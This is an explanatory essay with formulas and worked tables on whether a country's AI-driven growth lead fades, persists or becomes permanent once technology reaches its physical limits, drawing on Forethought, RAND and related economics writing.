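# Whether a temporary AI growth lead fades or becomes permanent at technological maturity

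## Growth leads, shares of output and the limits of technology

Several researchers who study the economics of advanced artificial intelligence think the country or bloc that leads in it could grow much faster than everyone else for some years. They disagree about how much of that lead would last. Technology probably cannot improve forever. If growth ends at some ceiling and the other countries reach it too, each country's output will depend on how much energy, matter and land it holds, and the years of fast growth may have changed little. But the others may never reach that ceiling, or the leader may by then have taken most of the unowned energy and matter. In either case, the lead could last indefinitely. The dispute draws on growth economics and on philosophical writing about the long-run future.

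### Shares and growth rates

A country's share of world output is its yearly output divided by the world's. Output is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services produced in a year. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world GDP, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

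A share of output is a ratio, so it changes only when growth rates differ. Output grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, which means its doubling time stays constant. Davidson puts the doubling time of national economies in recent history at roughly 30 years. In his example, the American economy starts at eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate. A century later, the gap in dollars is much larger, but the American economy is still eight times the size of the British one, so their shares are unchanged.

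Unequal growth rates change countries' shares of world output. Suppose that a country with a quarter of world output grows at 10 per cent a year while everyone else grows at 3 per cent. Its share passes one half after about 17 years and 90 per cent after about 50. Britain had a smaller lead of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, when its share of world GDP rose eightfold, according to Davidson. Its share fell back to a few per cent after other countries industrialised.

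Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Here two countries can draw apart even though they follow the same path. Davidson illustrates this with a curve on which the growth rate is proportional to output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this example, two countries start with outputs of 100 and 50, with no trade or copying between them. If k is set so that the larger one first doubles in 20 years, they develop as follows.

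| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 30 | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| 35 | 800 | 89 | 9 |

In year 40 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, which no economy can have, so a curve like this can describe growth for only a limited period.

The smaller country in the example reaches an output of 100 in year 40, the level the larger one had in year 0. Its lag, the time by which it trails the leader on the same path, is therefore 40 years. The lag stays the same at every later point on the curve, while the ratio of outputs goes from two to nine. A country can have a growth lead because it is growing faster than others or only because it is further along the same path, and much of the disagreement arises because some people look at the ratio and others at the lag.

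### The frontier and those behind it

The technological frontier is the most productive technology that anyone has. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology to advance, which is slow and expensive, while a laggard (any country, bloc or company behind the leader) can often copy. Economists call the spread of technology from its developers to others diffusion, whether it happens by trade, copying, hiring, licensing or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that already existed. Davidson gives an example from AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies.

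*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of two countries competing in AI, represents this with two terms for the advance of the follower's frontier, one for the follower's own research and one for knowledge transferred from the leader's frontier. The transfer term means the follower can catch up, at a speed that depends on how much knowledge the leader keeps from it. Without that term, a follower on the leader's path stays as far behind as it started, as in the table.

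### Technological maturity

The usual name for the end of this process, technological maturity, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level anyone could feasibly reach. A technologically mature civilisation might therefore still make small discoveries, but none that would raise its productivity by much.

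The reason to expect such a ceiling is that physics limits many of the processes that production depends on. A solar panel cannot deliver more energy than falls on it, thermodynamics limits the share of heat that an engine can convert into work, and a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases. Engineers can approach these limits but cannot pass them. Inferring a ceiling on overall productivity from these limits is an extrapolation, because people also pay for design, medicine and entertainment, and nobody has shown that the value of a film has a physical maximum. The extrapolation best supports a ceiling on physical production and computation, which matter most for one country's power over another.

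AI should run into limits too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, accepts that AI systems cannot keep improving AI software at an accelerating pace forever. However, the paper places the plateau far above today's level. On some measures, today's language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

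A ceiling on technology differs from a ceiling on resources, and the distinction matters throughout the debate. In the simplest terms,

output = productivity × resources

where productivity means output per unit of resource, and resources are usable energy, matter and land. Technological maturity caps productivity. It does not stop a country from producing more by getting hold of more resources, and there is plenty left to get hold of. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity produces energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth in turn receives, by Davidson's figure, less than a billionth of the energy that the Sun gives off. Going from present energy use to all the sunlight on Earth would take about 13 doublings, and going from there to the whole output of the Sun another 30 or so. If energy use doubled every 30 years, as output has done, that would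 keep humanity busy for about 1,300 years. If it doubled every year it would take about 43.

Once every country has reached technological maturity, productivity is the same everywhere, so each country's share of world output equals its resource share, the fraction of all usable resources that it controls. If a leader has 20 per cent of the world's resources and its technology is ten times as productive as everyone else's, it produces 71 per cent of world output. When the others reach the same technology, its share falls to 20 per cent, although its own output has not fallen. To keep its 71 per cent share, the leader would have to hold 71 per cent of the resources by the time the others catch up.

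All this assumes that resources are uniform and that countries use them equally well. These assumptions are simplifications, but they are good enough to show why a lead in technology and a lead in resources may develop quite differently.

### Why advanced AI raises the question

In today's economy, labour is the input that nobody can quickly increase. A company can order more machines, but it needs people to run and repair them, and extra machines without extra people add less and less to output. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this constraint would largely disappear if AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled human work. Robots could then mine materials, assemble more robots and build the factories and power stations they need. Output could buy more chips and robots, whose labour would produce more output. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting rapid growth in physical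 production an industrial explosion.

This loop on its own makes growth fast, but not necessarily accelerating. If each robot factory builds one copy of itself every year, the number of factories doubles every year, and the doubling time stays the same. Growth accelerates when technology improves, so that each generation of factories copies itself faster than the last. AI could drive that improvement too, because research is also a kind of labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4 per cent for human researchers. They conclude that once AI systems can do as much research as humans, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They also see roughly even odds of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without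 more hardware.

Estimates of how short doubling times might become are guesswork. The paper infers from current rates of manufacturing that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. It cites organisms that copy themselves within days or weeks as evidence that still faster growth is physically possible, but organisms do not have to manufacture computer chips. The 25-fold figure also has a weakness, because it multiplies trends in computing power and efficiency and so measures research capacity, not discoveries. Davidson thinks growth is likely to accelerate after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate both mental and physical work, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

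If those economists are right, the rest of the debate is much less urgent, because an AI leader might gain a few percentage points of world output, as leaders in earlier technologies did. If growth does accelerate, the table above applies, and a country that starts only slightly ahead can come to produce many times what its rivals produce without conquering anyone.

### From world domination to economic dominance

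The question grew out of an older one about power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single project might get so far ahead in AI that nobody could stop it. He introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a project's lead in technology and other respects that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage is relative to an agent's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage depends on how far the leader is ahead of its contemporaries, who can catch up.

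Bostrom's scenario seemed most plausible if AI progress came in a sudden jump inside one project. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a jump was unnecessary. If AI arrives gradually and in many places, as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be as overwhelming as a 30-year lead would have been in the industrial era. A project could hold such a lead by keeping its innovations secret. The argument depended on leaks not speeding up as much as innovation. Kokotajlo later withdrew an important part of it because it confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

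Other writers doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who have only today's systems. But it expects rivals who are only slightly behind to stay close, partly because companies cannot at present prevent states from stealing their models. States that feared subjugation could also resort to sabotage or armed attack.

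Davidson's August 2025 essay moved the discussion from weapons to growth. He asked whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, without aggression or violations of international norms. He tentatively concluded that it could, if it made a serious effort to stop its technology from spreading. He set aside the important possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

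The most formal treatment so far is Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". Sytsma's simulations of two competing blocs produce this regime under some assumptions and convergence under others. Because the definition is limited to strategic timescales, it leaves open the possibility that a follower could be unable to catch up for the decades that matter to a government and still draw level once the leader has nothing left to invent.

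The literature contains three positions, which are not strict rivals, since Davidson has sympathy for all of them. The first is that the lead fades, because growth in technology ends at maturity, the laggards eventually reach maturity too, and shares of output again follow shares of resources. The second is that the lead keeps compounding, because the leader's advantages in AI, output and investment reinforce one another faster than diffusion can erode them. The third is that the leader can make its advantage permanent by using its time ahead to take unclaimed resources, above all the sunlight and matter beyond Earth.

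## The case that a lead fades when technology reaches its limits

Davidson makes this case briefly in his essay for Forethought, leading up to an argument about space. He imagines that the United States has pulled far ahead in technology and produces 90 per cent of world output. Unless it takes new resources, he writes, it will "eventually hit the ultimate limits on technology and stop growing", and other countries will then catch up.

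The case is stronger than it may look, because the laggards only have to keep improving after the leader has run out of improvements to make. They can do this without out-inventing the leader, stealing its designs or persuading it to share them. Davidson gives no derivation, so the one below is original, as are the worked examples. It shows how large the lead can become in the meantime and what could stop it from closing.

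### How a lag becomes a gap in output

As before, output is productivity times resources. Let A(t) be the leader's output per unit of resource in year t, which reflects both what the leader knows and the machines it has built. Suppose a laggard follows the same path τ years behind, so that its productivity in year t is A(t − τ). The ratio of the leader's productivity to the laggard's is then

A(t) / A(t − τ) = exp( ∫ g(s) ds ), integrated from s = t − τ to s = t

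where g(s) is the growth rate of the leader's productivity at time s. The integral adds up the leader's growth over the last τ years. It leaves out everything earlier, because the laggard has had that growth too. The formula is simpler in doublings: if the leader's productivity has doubled n times in the last τ years, the leader is 2ⁿ times as productive as the laggard.

The ratio stays constant with n under exponential growth and rises with n under superexponential growth. Once growth stops, the leader's past doublings gradually drop out of the τ-year window. After τ years none are left, so the integral is zero and the ratio is exp(0) = 1.

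To get from productivity to shares of output, let r be the leader's resource share and ρ the productivity ratio, and suppose that all other countries trail by the same lag. The leader's share of world output is

rρ / (rρ + 1 − r)

which equals r when ρ is 1. Take a leader with 30 per cent of the world's resources and a lead of one year. The table shows its share of output once each growth rate has lasted for at least a year.

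| Doubling time | Productivity ratio | Leader's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.03 | 31% |
| 1 year | 2 | 46% |
| 3 months | 16 | 87% |
| No further growth | 1 | 30% |

At roughly today's pace of growth, a one-year lead adds about one percentage point to the leader's share of world output. If output doubles every three months, a leader with the same head start produces almost seven times as much as everyone else combined. A year after the leader stops growing, its share returns to what it would have been without the lead.

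The gap can start to close well before technological maturity. The logarithm of the ratio of the leader's productivity to the laggard's changes at the rate g(t) − g(t − τ), where g(t) is the leader's growth rate today and g(t − τ) is the laggard's. Since the laggard grows today as fast as the leader did τ years ago, it gains on the leader whenever the leader's growth is slower than it was then. The laggard grows faster only because it goes through the leader's period of fast growth τ years later. In the example, the laggards go from a sixteenth of the leader's productivity to parity in a single year without copying anything.

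### Related arguments in the literature

The published result closest to this formula comes from work on poor countries. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models an economy as a long list of tasks. Firms automate each task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but in poor countries wages are lower and machines are harder to finance and run, so firms there automate each task D years later than firms at the frontier. AI's boost to growth also arrives D years later.

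He then compares a poor country with an imaginary version of itself that gets the boost immediately. The logarithm of the ratio between their incomes equals the boost summed over the last D years. Ordinary growth doesn't affect this ratio because both versions share it. In his central scenario, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth after a 15-year transition, and the lag is ten years. The delayed country then has about a fifth of the income it would have had without the lag.

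Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the essay the note accompanies, compares this to a descent in the Tour de France. When the first of two riders 30 seconds apart starts downhill, the distance between them grows, even if both pedal equally hard. The comparison also fits the end of growth, because if the finish line is at the foot of the hill, the second rider still arrives 30 seconds after the first.

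Three of the continuations the essay considers match the three shapes of growth. If growth stays high but stops accelerating, the fivefold gap remains. If the boost keeps growing, so does the gap. If the boost is temporary, the gap closes, because the follower is still getting the last part of the boost after the frontier has slowed down. Latham-Proença does not tie the temporary boost to technological maturity, but a ceiling on productivity guarantees that the boost is temporary. It leaves only a finite amount of growth to come, which cannot keep a gap open forever.

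He also describes a fourth continuation, in which poor countries grow faster than the frontier while growth everywhere is still high. That would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. He thinks it unwise to count on this, because so much of the gain from AI would depend on expensive machines. Convergence at the ceiling requires less, since it can happen even if every country has to pay for its own machines and work out its own designs.

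The ceiling argument differs from the more familiar reason for expecting leads to fade, which is diffusion. Sytsma's RAND report on decisive economic advantage describes a view of AGI as "transformative but ultimately diffusive", in which rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until early advantages have eroded. Sytsma accepts that the great technological leads of the past did erode, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. But they eroded while the frontier was still moving, so they are evidence for diffusion and provide little evidence about ceilings. The two mechanisms can work together, because diffusion shortens the lag and a ceiling eventually makes any remaining lag irrelevant.

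Sytsma also warns that convergence in capabilities is not the same as convergence in economic outcomes. This is right, because countries with the same technology can still hold very different amounts of resources. Only the part of the leader's share that came from being ahead fades.

The leader does keep some benefit. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what humanity would gain if all progress ran one year ahead of schedule. Every future improvement in quality of life would arrive a year earlier. If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, people would have one less year at today's quality of life and one more at the final level.

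The same reasoning gives the total value of a lead between countries. With a lead of τ years, the leader's total extra output over all time from a given stock of resources equals τ years of output at maturity minus τ years of output at the starting level. A one-year lead is therefore worth about one year of the leader's own mature production. This one-time gain is huge by today's standards, but if the mature economy lasts a million years, it is about a millionth of what the leader will produce.

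### What a longer lag changes

A longer lag makes the leader's peak higher and postpones the convergence. Suppose that productivity doubles every 25 years until year 0, every year for the next five years, and every three months for the three years after that. Technology is mature in year 8 and growth stops, after 17 doublings since year 0 have made productivity about 130,000 times as high. The leader again holds 30 per cent of the world's resources.

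| Year | Leader's share with a 1-year lag | Leader's share with a 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 33% |
| 5 | 46% | 93% |
| 6 | 87% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 87% | 99.99% |
| 9 | 30% | 99.97% |
| 12 | 30% | 87% |
| 13 | 30% | 30% |

With a five-year lag, the leader produces more than 99 per cent of world output for about five years, but its share falls to 30 per cent in year 13. With a 50-year lag, its share would not fall that far until year 58. By then, many people would have lived most of their lives under an order that seemed permanent.

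The lead can fade even if the lag grows. A laggard with fewer chips and laboratories might need 20 years for progress that took the leader five, and so fall further behind in time. It still catches up if it eventually reaches the ceiling, because the leader cannot advance past that point. The lead also shrinks if both sides only get close to the ceiling. If the leader is at 99 per cent of the maximum and the laggards are at 95 per cent, the leader's 30 per cent of resources gives it about 31 per cent of output.

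Refusing to trade would lengthen the lag because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, in Davidson's example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. He supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. That would undo about 1.6 doublings, so if output doubles every year, the break would set a laggard back by about 19 months. It would set the leader back too.

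An economy can be larger than another without being technologically ahead of it. In a footnote, Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than the laggard's, with both growing at 3 per cent, and treats the leader as 14 years ahead on the same path. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the laggard. But converting size into time this way is valid only if the leader's economy is larger because it is further along the path. If it has the same technology and 50 per cent more land and energy, the lag τ is zero and the productivity advantage never appears.

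The lag may also shorten as growth accelerates. Latham-Proença treats the lag as the time machine costs take to fall far enough to offset a poor country's disadvantage. If machines are ten times less attractive there, relative to labour, than at the frontier, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. If the cost halves every year, the lag is a little over three years, and if it halves every three months, about ten months. Faster growth means more doublings per year but a shorter lag, and the two effects can cancel out. He therefore thinks a very fast takeoff and a long lag fit together poorly.

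If he is right, the table exaggerates the leader's peak. However, the lag he describes comes from the cost of using machines that are for sale. A lag caused by secrecy or a refusal to sell need not shrink as machines get cheaper.

### Why accumulated capital does not preserve the lead

A leader would end its boom with far more robots, factories and power stations than anyone else, and would still own them after others learned to build the same ones. One might naturally expect this capital to preserve the lead.

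Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the best argument that income gaps would persist even if every country had the same technology. They argue that poor countries have been able to grow quickly because imported equipment and know-how can make their abundant labour more productive. Full automation removes this source of catch-up growth, because machines do the work instead. Output becomes roughly proportional to capital, and relative incomes per person stay proportional to the capital per person that countries started with. Someone in a country with ten times as much capital per person would remain about ten times as rich.

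The conclusion holds as long as each additional robot is as useful as the last, which cannot remain true when resources are fixed. Once a country has covered all the land it is willing to use for solar panels, for example, another panel would only shade the existing ones. Let k be capital per unit of resource, and let k* be the level of k above which more capital adds no output. A leader at k* can replace machines as they wear out but has no productive use for more of them. A laggard with the same technology keeps building until it also reaches k*, after which both produce the same amount per unit of resource.

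Returns to capital might instead diminish gradually, so that another machine always adds something but less than the one before. A standard way to write this is

Y = B K^α R^(1−α)

where Y is output, B is the level of technology, K is capital and R is resources. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly returns diminish. Two countries with the same technology, saving rate and depreciation end up with the same capital per unit of resource, whatever they had at the start. The country with more machines per unit of resource loses more of them to wear each year, and each of its machines produces less with which to replace them.

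How fast this happens depends heavily on α. If a tenth of all machines wear out every year, the gap eventually halves about every 14 years when α is 0.5, but only about every 69 years when it is 0.9. When α is exactly 1, the case Trammell and Patel describe, the gap never closes. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stresses how special that case is. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth becomes finite.

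If returns diminish gradually, the leader still has one way to stay ahead, which is to save more. At α = 0.9, a country that invests a share of its income one-fifth higher than the others' ends up with about five times their output per unit of resource, and it keeps that advantage as long as it keeps saving more. The laggards could raise their saving, but nothing forces them to. Convergence is therefore more reliable where capital reaches a hard physical limit, such as the supply of sunlight, than where returns diminish gradually.

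Trammell and Patel accept that resources would matter most in the end. The owners of natural resources now receive around 5 per cent of world income, and they think this share may stay low for a long time. But they expect it to rise to 100 per cent as the world approaches technological maturity and fills up with solar panels and robot factories. Income would then go to whoever owns the resources, as in the case for a fading lead. They make no claim about how long growth would last before then. They dispute what would happen before maturity, when a large stock of capital could keep a country ahead without any technological lead.

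### The assumptions behind convergence

The leader's share returns to its original resource share only if all of the following hold:

- Technology has a ceiling, and growth in productivity ends there.
- Every laggard reaches the same ceiling sooner or later.
- Capital per unit of resource also saturates, and does so at the same level everywhere.
- Resource shares do not change during the lead, whether by purchase, conquest or new claims.
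- The leader does not use force to keep the others behind.

Even a partial failure can matter. The next table shows the share of output that the leader with 30 per cent of the world's resources has after all growth has ended.

| What goes differently | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Laggards stop at half the leader's productivity | 46% |
| Laggards stop at a tenth of it | 81% |
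| Leader acquires half of the laggards' resources | 65% |
| Leader acquires half of their resources, and they stop at half its productivity | 79% |

If laggards stop at half the leader's productivity, the leader permanently keeps 46 per cent of output. A one-year lead gave it the same share when productivity doubled every year, but only temporarily.

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objects in the EA Forum's copy of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*. He argues that in the past, followers often never completed the leader's curve, rather than tracing it after a fixed delay, and that much of the world still lacks full use of electricity two generations on. Latham-Proença concedes in reply that his own assumption is probably too optimistic, and that bad infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could leave poor countries at a lower endpoint.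 In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) similarly caution that a technology can spread widely without productivity converging if countries differ in their capacity to use it.

The historical record cannot settle whether a lead fades at technological maturity, because technology has never stopped advancing. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving. If growth runs at 2 per cent a year, a 25-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 160 years. While the leader is still growing, a country that will catch up very slowly can look exactly like one that never will. Advanced AI could also change what holds countries back, because a country could import much of the engineering and management it lacks along with the machines, though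 it could not import peace or a decent government in the same way.

A leader could acquire others' resources peacefully. With 87 per cent of world output, it can outbid everyone for land, mines and energy rights, which may be cheap while such resources earn only 5 per cent of world income. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners already own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's. To make its 87 per cent share permanent, the leader in the example would have to buy around four-fifths of the resources that others hold.

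Owners who understood how fast productivity was growing would ask for a high price. Suppose that productivity doubles every three months and a landowner in a lagging country is offered ten years' worth of the land's current output. A year later, the landowner's own country will have technology that makes the land 16 times as productive, so the offer would equal less than eight months of output at that point. A patient owner would refuse, but a poor one might accept, as might an official who stood to gain personally from the sale. Even then, the land would stay inside the lagging country's borders, where its government could tax the output. With resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the sunlight in the solar system, there is no seller who could refuse and no government that could tax the output.

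A leader could use force to prevent convergence in several ways. It could conquer territory, which would directly raise its share of resources. It could sabotage its rivals' factories and AI projects so persistently that they make no progress and their lag grows by a year every year. Or it could keep them below the ceiling by forbidding them certain technologies. Neither the lag formula nor Davidson's analysis accounts for force. But a government that understood the formula would know roughly when its advantage would end. In the example with the five-year lag, it would have until year 13, and for five of the years before that it would control more than 99 per cent of world output.

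## The case that a lead keeps compounding

A lag of fixed length stops mattering once growth ends, but a lead would be harder to close if being ahead made a country advance faster than those behind it. Davidson argues that a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. In Sytsma's model, better AI, wider use of AI and more hardware reinforce one another, and a leader can pull away even if AI never becomes able to improve itself.

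### Growth that rises with size

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson assumes that every economy follows the same accelerating curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Because k is the same for all of them, an economy of size 2 grows twice as fast as one of size 1. Taking reciprocals makes it easier to see where that leads:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The two reciprocals start at 1/2 and 1 and both fall by k every year, so they always differ by 1/2. When the larger economy is enormous, its reciprocal is close to zero and the smaller economy's is close to 1/2, which means the smaller economy has only grown to a size of about 2.

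More generally, if the leader starts out R times as large as the laggard, then once the leader has grown m-fold, it is 1 + m(R − 1) times as large as the laggard. A leader that starts at twice the laggard's size therefore produces 99 per cent of their combined output after growing 98-fold. The table shows the same calculation for other starting shares.

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 99% | Doublings |
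|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49-fold | 5.6 |
| 67% | 98-fold | 6.6 |
| 60% | 196-fold | 7.6 |
| 55% | 441-fold | 8.8 |
| 50.5% | about 4,900-fold | 12.2 |

A leader with barely more than half of output needs about 12 doublings to end up with almost all of it, which would take more than 350 years at today's pace. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to get that far, but he thinks both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks near the limits of technology.

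The formula assumes that research results stay inside the economy that produces them. A large economy is usually expected to grow faster because it does more research and all its firms can use the results. If discoveries crossed borders freely, a smaller economy would draw on the same research, and the larger one's size would not make it grow faster.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

When countries trade extensively, the formula applies to the trading bloc rather than to each country. If America and Britain trade extensively, for example, the growth of each depends on what both produce. Davidson therefore expects larger blocs to grow faster, whatever the size of their members. If America, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while all other countries traded with each other, their bloc would start three times as large as the American economy. By the time the bloc had grown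 tenfold, America's share of world output would have fallen below 5 per cent.

In a footnote, Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share of world output by trading with members of the other bloc separately. A country whose share shrinks towards zero without a deal cannot demand much, and the natural compromise is to split the gains so that everyone's share stays the same. Trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years either.

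A leader that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that AI could lift one country that high, citing Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. An eightfold rise in that ratio would give it about 72 per cent of world output, and the same rise in China's ratio would give China two-thirds.

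This analogy is loose. The period begins more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, so industrialisation cannot account for the whole rise. Britain also had much more room to grow. It gained seven percentage points of world output, whereas the United States would have to gain almost fifty.

An alliance could pass the threshold without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States (25 per cent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) together produce just over half of world output. But if Canada left, the remaining members would be the smaller bloc, which the formula puts at a disadvantage. These figures leave out any lead in AI itself, which would add to the alliance's advantage.

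The leader would also lose whatever it used to buy from the countries it cut off. Davidson answers that even if a sudden break reduced output everywhere to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. This argument requires both sides to lose about the same share of their output. If the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose half of theirs, both sides end up producing the same amount and the leader no longer has a majority.

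A leader could reduce the damage by cutting its ties gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate a trade deal that preserved its majority. And if output doubled every week, as Davidson thinks it eventually might, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little. But a break does so little harm only once growth is already very fast, and by then the others may have had years to buy and copy the leader's technology.

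In the discussion below the Forethought essay, Davidson also argues that a company such as ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand much of the profit from working with the leader, or wait six months and deal with the laggard instead. Kokotajlo replies that a leader with superintelligent AI could buy the company, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson expects any such workaround to take many months, which could use up a six-month lead.

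### Blocking the spread of technology

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. He worries partly that copying is easy, but also that the leader's own companies would want to sell their technology. When an American company sells robots to a German one, both gain. Other German companies then learn how the robots work, which reduces America's future share of world output, but neither company in the sale bears that loss. The American government would have to ban such sales or make foreign buyers pay for what their country learns, and Davidson thinks making them pay would take very impressive coordination.

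He describes how an American-led alliance might manage it by extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or how a Chinese-led alliance might do so with the opposite aim. He also describes how a small group might manage it by seizing power and using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

The third is a single company, which would find it easier to refuse deals that helped its rivals. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before others caught up, its stock of machines would have to double every month. He expects a doubling time of about a year right after AGI, but thinks much faster doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. He considers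 the company scenario plausible but unlikely.

He tentatively answers yes, but only if a country or bloc makes such an effort, and he does not know whether any would. He is also "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc from passing 90 per cent of world output.

The effort would make the leader poorer for a time, since it would have to turn down profitable trade. In another footnote, Davidson suggests that this might benefit the leader in the long run, if world output plateaus with the leader holding a larger share. But unless the leader had also taken new resources, the advantage it gave up trade for would end when growth stopped.

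### Three gaps that reinforce one another

Sytsma's model does not require the leader to produce half of world output, or even to be the larger bloc. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and it tracks how far apart they are in three respects:

- Δx is the gap in technology quality, or how productive each unit of human or AI labour is.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, or how far each bloc has put AI to work across its economy.
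- Δh is the gap in hardware, which covers chips, data centres and the energy to run them.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. It is 0 when the blocs are equal, 0.69 when the leader is twice as far along and 4.6 when it is 100 times as far along. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, so deploying more AI has the same effect as adding workers. The gap in income per person is then

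Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in capital per person and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If investment responds quickly, the capital gap matches the other two combined, and the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. A leader with twice the technology quality and twice the deployment then has four times the income per person.

Countries already differ widely in how much they use AI. Anthropic (2025) compared each country's use of Claude, its AI system, with the use expected from its population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person. Use rose strongly with income. But Singapore gets much of its AI from foreign companies, so a country can lead in deployment while another gains the experience and revenue.

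Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start and fade after a few months. Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader. At λx = −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve AI faster, so the technology gap widens on its own. Sytsma treats this as the mark of an intelligence explosion.

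The remaining terms link the gaps. Deployment improves technology through experience (with strength β), better technology leads to more deployment (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). Hardware also limits deployment. If the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, τ narrows the deployment gap, and only the deployment that the hardware can support contributes to learning.

### Two thresholds without self-improving AI

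The more surprising results concern the case in which λx is negative, so that technology gaps shrink when left alone. A leader can still pull away if the links between the gaps are strong enough. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this feedback loop a development flywheel. To see where the condition comes from, suppose the leader has a technology gap of 1. That sustains a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, where the push from better technology equals the deployment gap's natural decay. A deployment gap of that size in turn sustains a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this is more than 1, the technology gap keeps growing.

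Suppose both gaps decay at 20 per cent a year, so λxλz = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades and the gaps eventually halve about every 14 years. If β and ρ are both 0.25 and the follower copies just as quickly as before, the product is 0.0625 and the gaps eventually double about every 14 years.

When hardware is scarce, deployment cannot run ahead of it, and a different loop matters. Income buys hardware, hardware makes more deployment possible, deployment improves technology, and better technology raises income. With fast investment, the gaps widen if

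βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here too, the right-hand side measures how quickly the gaps decay. Reinvestment appears on both sides because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. If technology and hardware gaps each decay at 20 per cent a year and μ is 0.1, the lead grows as long as β exceeds 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, almost four times the highest value in Sytsma's simulations.

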